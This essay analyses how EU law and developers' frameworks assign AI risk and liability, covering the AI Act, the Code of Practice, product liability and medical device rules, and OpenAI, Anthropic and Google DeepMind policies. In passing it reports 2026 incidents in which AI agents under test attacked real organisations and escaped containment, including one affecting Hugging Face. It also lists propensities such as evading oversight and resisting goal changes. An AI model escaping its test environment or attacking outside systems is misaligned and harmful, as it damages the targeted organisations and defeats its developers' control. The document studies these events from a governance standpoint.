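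The Act treats general-purpose models separately and defines them as models that can do a wide range of tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" (wording from the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 100*). The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, whatever the model is used for.

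The two passages are compatible. One can say that a model is only a component and still trace a risk to its abilities, unless one also holds reading (d), that a component's properties reveal nothing about hazard. The lawmakers also considered context. To count as systemic, a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its foreseeable effects, and be able to spread to the products built on the model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". *Recital 110* also mentions misuse, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. This is close to the argument that a widely used model deserves attention even if most of the products built on it are harmless.

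The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones. Under a literal reading, a model could therefore lose its high-impact capabilities when competitors overtake it, even if its weights and users have not changed.

### What the Code of Practice counts as a source of risk

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote its chapter on safety and security. They define a source of systemic risk as "a factor which alone or in combination with other factors" might give rise to it. A source therefore need not be sufficient by itself, much as in ISO/IEC's broad definition of a hazard. They list 37 examples:

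| Kind of source | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Hacking, evading human oversight, controlling physical systems |
| Propensities (tendencies) | 10 | Making things up, acting without regard for the law, resisting changes to its goals |
| Affordances and context | 13 | Access to tools, the way the developer releases the model, the number of users, the motives of malicious people |

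The first two groups are in the model and most of the third is around it. The division is not exact, since the third group includes how easily an attacker can remove a model's guardrails, which depends partly on its training. The experiments with changed surroundings also showed that tendencies shift with the setting. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise emphasises that developers must look beyond capabilities.

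The chapter applies only to providers of models, "and not AI systems", but Samwald and colleagues expect those providers to consider, as far as they can foresee them, the software around the model and the computing power available to it. Evaluators must get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and work at least as hard as a malicious user would to bring out its abilities. They must also match the tools and set-up that customers are likely to use, and test whether the safeguards hold under attack. A developer that did this would learn much of the model's row in the table of Therac programs, and something about the column.

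The chapter's term *safe reference model* conflicts with McDermid's formula that software cannot be safe of itself. A developer may do less work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or reached the market before the chapter appeared, the developer must know it well, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk, and there must be no sign that it could cause harm in a materially different way. Comparing components like this is defensible, as is ranking the corrected Therac program above the flawed one. But calling the reference model "safe" overstates what the procedure shows, especially when the model qualifies partly because of its release date.

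### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In a separate set of requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Developers with deficient safeguards face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

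The incidents of the summer, when agents under test attacked real organisations, gave the AI Office its first hard case. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She described requests for information as the first step and investigations as a possible later one, though several news reports call the current requests an investigation.

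It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested, because its definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the regulators' powers extend when models escape from tests, as one of Google's models also did. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, think the gap leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

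On that view, the law does not cover a model's weights while the test environment contains them, but does once they reach somebody else's servers. This applies the context argument to jurisdiction, and it is a poor way to prevent accidents, because the duty to contain a model would begin when containment failed. Korzekwa's objection to treating AI like an ordinary product also applies here, since harm can occur before release. The Code, which is voluntary, partly fills the gap. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development.

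The Commission's questions about security, outside testers and monitoring mostly concern what surrounds a model. Virkkunen also said, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That remark places the danger in the system itself and leaves no room for a release in which safeguards make a dangerous ability hard to reach.

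### Medical software, regulated by use

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 regulates software according to its intended use. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The label, instructions and advertising show this intention. General-purpose software is not a medical device, even when a hospital uses it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in risk class IIa, but it moves up to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

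A company that sold the tool for drafting medication instructions to guide treatment could well be selling a medical device. It would then have to analyse the empty frequency box and the pharmacist's screen before a patient took methotrexate every day. The public assistant, built on the same weights, could tell the same patient "take one tablet daily" without being a device, provided that its developer did not promote it for treatment. Regulation by use gives analysts a definite system to work on, but it depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose for the product, and people ask chatbots about their medicines anyway. Medical device regulation also does not address the stranger who wants to make a toxic gas.

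### Liability for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link where the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

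Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the products that people are likely to connect it to, and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. So the defect belongs to the product, but courts judge it by the product's likely use and surroundings. This resembles the weaker sense of calling software hazardous, which is that it behaves dangerously in some foreseeable context.

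Under the directive, if a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's manufacturer can be liable alongside the product's manufacturer. In the methotrexate case, the patient could sue the company that sold the drafting tool. She could also sue the model's developer, but only if the model itself was defective. The developer could argue that the fault lay in the software that passed on only the boxes, because the model had copied "weekly" correctly whenever it received a complete prescription. She could reply that a model that fills a blank with a guess, without warning anyone, is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

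The law is less clear when the harm comes from advice alone. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service and not part of the printed paper. The new directive also excludes information from its definition of a product. A chatbot is software, which is a product, but it gives its user information, so courts will have to decide which description applies. The energy argument may therefore return as a legal question about whether a chatbot's output is part of the program.

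The directive would do little for most of the losses in the earlier examples. It compensates people, not companies, so Hugging Face could not claim under it. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A breach of privacy does not trigger liability by itself. Free software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, which may matter for some published weights. If a poisoner used a model's instructions, his part in the harm would not by itself reduce the developer's liability, but his victim would first have to persuade a court that the model was defective.

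### Company thresholds

The largest developers' own rules mostly start from what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. A model at *High* could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a model at *Critical* could open up unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development.

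The Critical rule is based on the premise that a model can already do damage in the laboratory. It reflects Korzekwa's point more fully than the AI Act does, at least on the narrower reading of the Act. A model's ability triggers the rule, but the response is to control the model's surroundings. Feakins and colleagues' question about thresholds also applies here, because an attack on one company, such as Hugging Face, falls far below this standard of severe harm.

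GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the rule. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and paused some internal work on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations. According to Axios, OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. So OpenAI can still release a model it rates Critical, but the safeguards have to be in place earlier, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are adequate.

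Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It still assesses models against thresholds of ability, such as the CB-1 and CB-2 levels for weapons. But Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That condition depends on competitors' progress rather than on the model or its use, so two identical models with identical safeguards could lead to different decisions. Anthropic can argue that a pause achieves little if another developer releases an equally capable model, but every developer close to its rivals could make the same argument.

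Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", which an early version, quoted by McDermid and colleagues, defined as "thresholds at which models may pose heightened risk without additional mitigation". Under this definition, the risk depends on both the model's ability and the missing safeguard, which is close to a hazard in the system-safety sense. The early version graded deployment controls in steps, starting with training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A later step asked for a safety case showing that the number of incidents would stay below a set level, with outside attacks to check it. McDermid and colleagues found this puzzling, because nobody would accept even one incident of the worst kind. They suggest that an "incident" could mean that one of several barriers had been triggered, so that more than one would have to fail before anyone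 came to harm. The final step was to prevent all access to the ability, which was still an open research problem. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its reviews to some large uses of models inside the company, so it too no longer waits for a public release.

### One model, two products

In September 2026 Anthropic offered one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved users, as it had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The pair is a useful test of the rules because the two products differ only in their safeguards and in who can use them.

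| Rule | How it would treat the pair |
|---|---|
| AI Act and its Code | Probably one model with one set of capabilities, released in two ways |
| Product Liability Directive | Probably two products, since the public and a vetted partner are entitled to expect different things |
| Medical Device Regulation | Neither is a device unless somebody sells it for a medical purpose |
| Anthropic's own thresholds | One finding about ability, two sets of safeguards |

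These are inferences, as no court or regulator has ruled on the pair. The case also shows that a rule with a single label per model can mislead. If regulators classed a model only by its strongest version, Anthropic would gain no legal benefit from putting classifiers on the public one. Looking only at the public version would miss the risk that someone steals the weights.

### Whom the claim would make responsible

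Some people worry that the system-safety claim helps developers avoid blame. If a model can't be hazardous by itself, its developer can say that it sold a component and that the hazard arose in somebody else's system. The AI Act transfers responsibility in a similar way. A company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, which the EU has postponed. The rule makes sense for the hospital's supplier, which knows what the tool is for, but the supplier can't inspect the training data or see inside the model. In recital 101, lawmakers therefore gave model providers "a particular role and responsibility" towards the companies that build on their models, because those companies need to understand what they are using.

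In Leveson's method, STPA, responsibility follows control, and the developer controls the model's training, its filters and access to it. The claim that software is not hazardous on its own would therefore excuse a developer only if someone drew the system boundary to exclude the developer.

Dobbe reaches a similar conclusion by asking who can foresee the harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* described malfunctions as a cause of "unintended harm", and he asks whose intentions the phrase refers to. A lay user may be unable to tell that a system is malfunctioning. Once a kind of error is known to occur, however, the companies that develop and deploy the system can foresee it, so he thinks preventing it is their job. Otherwise the user becomes a *moral crumple zone*, the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system over which she had little control.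 The pharmacist who approved the methotrexate sheet is an obvious candidate, because other people designed the screen that hid the prescription from her.

Dobbe's rule doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between developer and deployer. Any developer of a language model can foresee that it will sometimes fill in missing information with a likely guess, but only someone who knows the hospital's records can foresee that the frequency box will be empty.

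In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor think that the opposite belief, that safety is a property of models, survives because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. Companies could establish whether a model was safe enough to release, and researchers could apply their technical methods. Accountability would also be fairly clear, because a company would be liable only if its guarantee about the model failed. Either belief can protect a developer, which can say that the model passed its tests if safety belongs to the model, or that the customer built the dangerous part if safety depends on use.

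Narayanan and Kapoor admit that rejecting the convenient belief makes responsibility for misuse "extremely messy". They would start by requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also cite the principle of the *least cost avoider*, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose n companies build on a flawed model. Each could guard against the flaw at a cost G, or the developer could correct it once at a cost F, which includes any usefulness that honest customers lose. The developer should act if F is less than nG. That is very likely when a phrase switches off refusals in a thousand products. For the pharmacist's screen, n is 1, and the hospital or its supplier can fix the problem far more cheaply.

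The principle works less well when the cheapest defence is outside both companies. Against phishing, that defence is an email scanner, whose operator did not choose to release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor note that such defences place a large burden on the rest of society. For example, everyone now has to judge photographs and videos differently, because a realistic image is no longer evidence that something happened. They think developers should morally bear some of this burden, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but in 2024 they saw no legal tool for requiring it. The Product Liability Directive gives a legal claim to people injured by a defective product, but this does not extend to people who can no longer trust a video.

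The EU planned separate rules to make it easier to hold AI providers accountable for harm but shelved them, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says in the article that developers must deal with safety risks before a model reaches the market, but that "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a model hacks a website after its provider has sold it.
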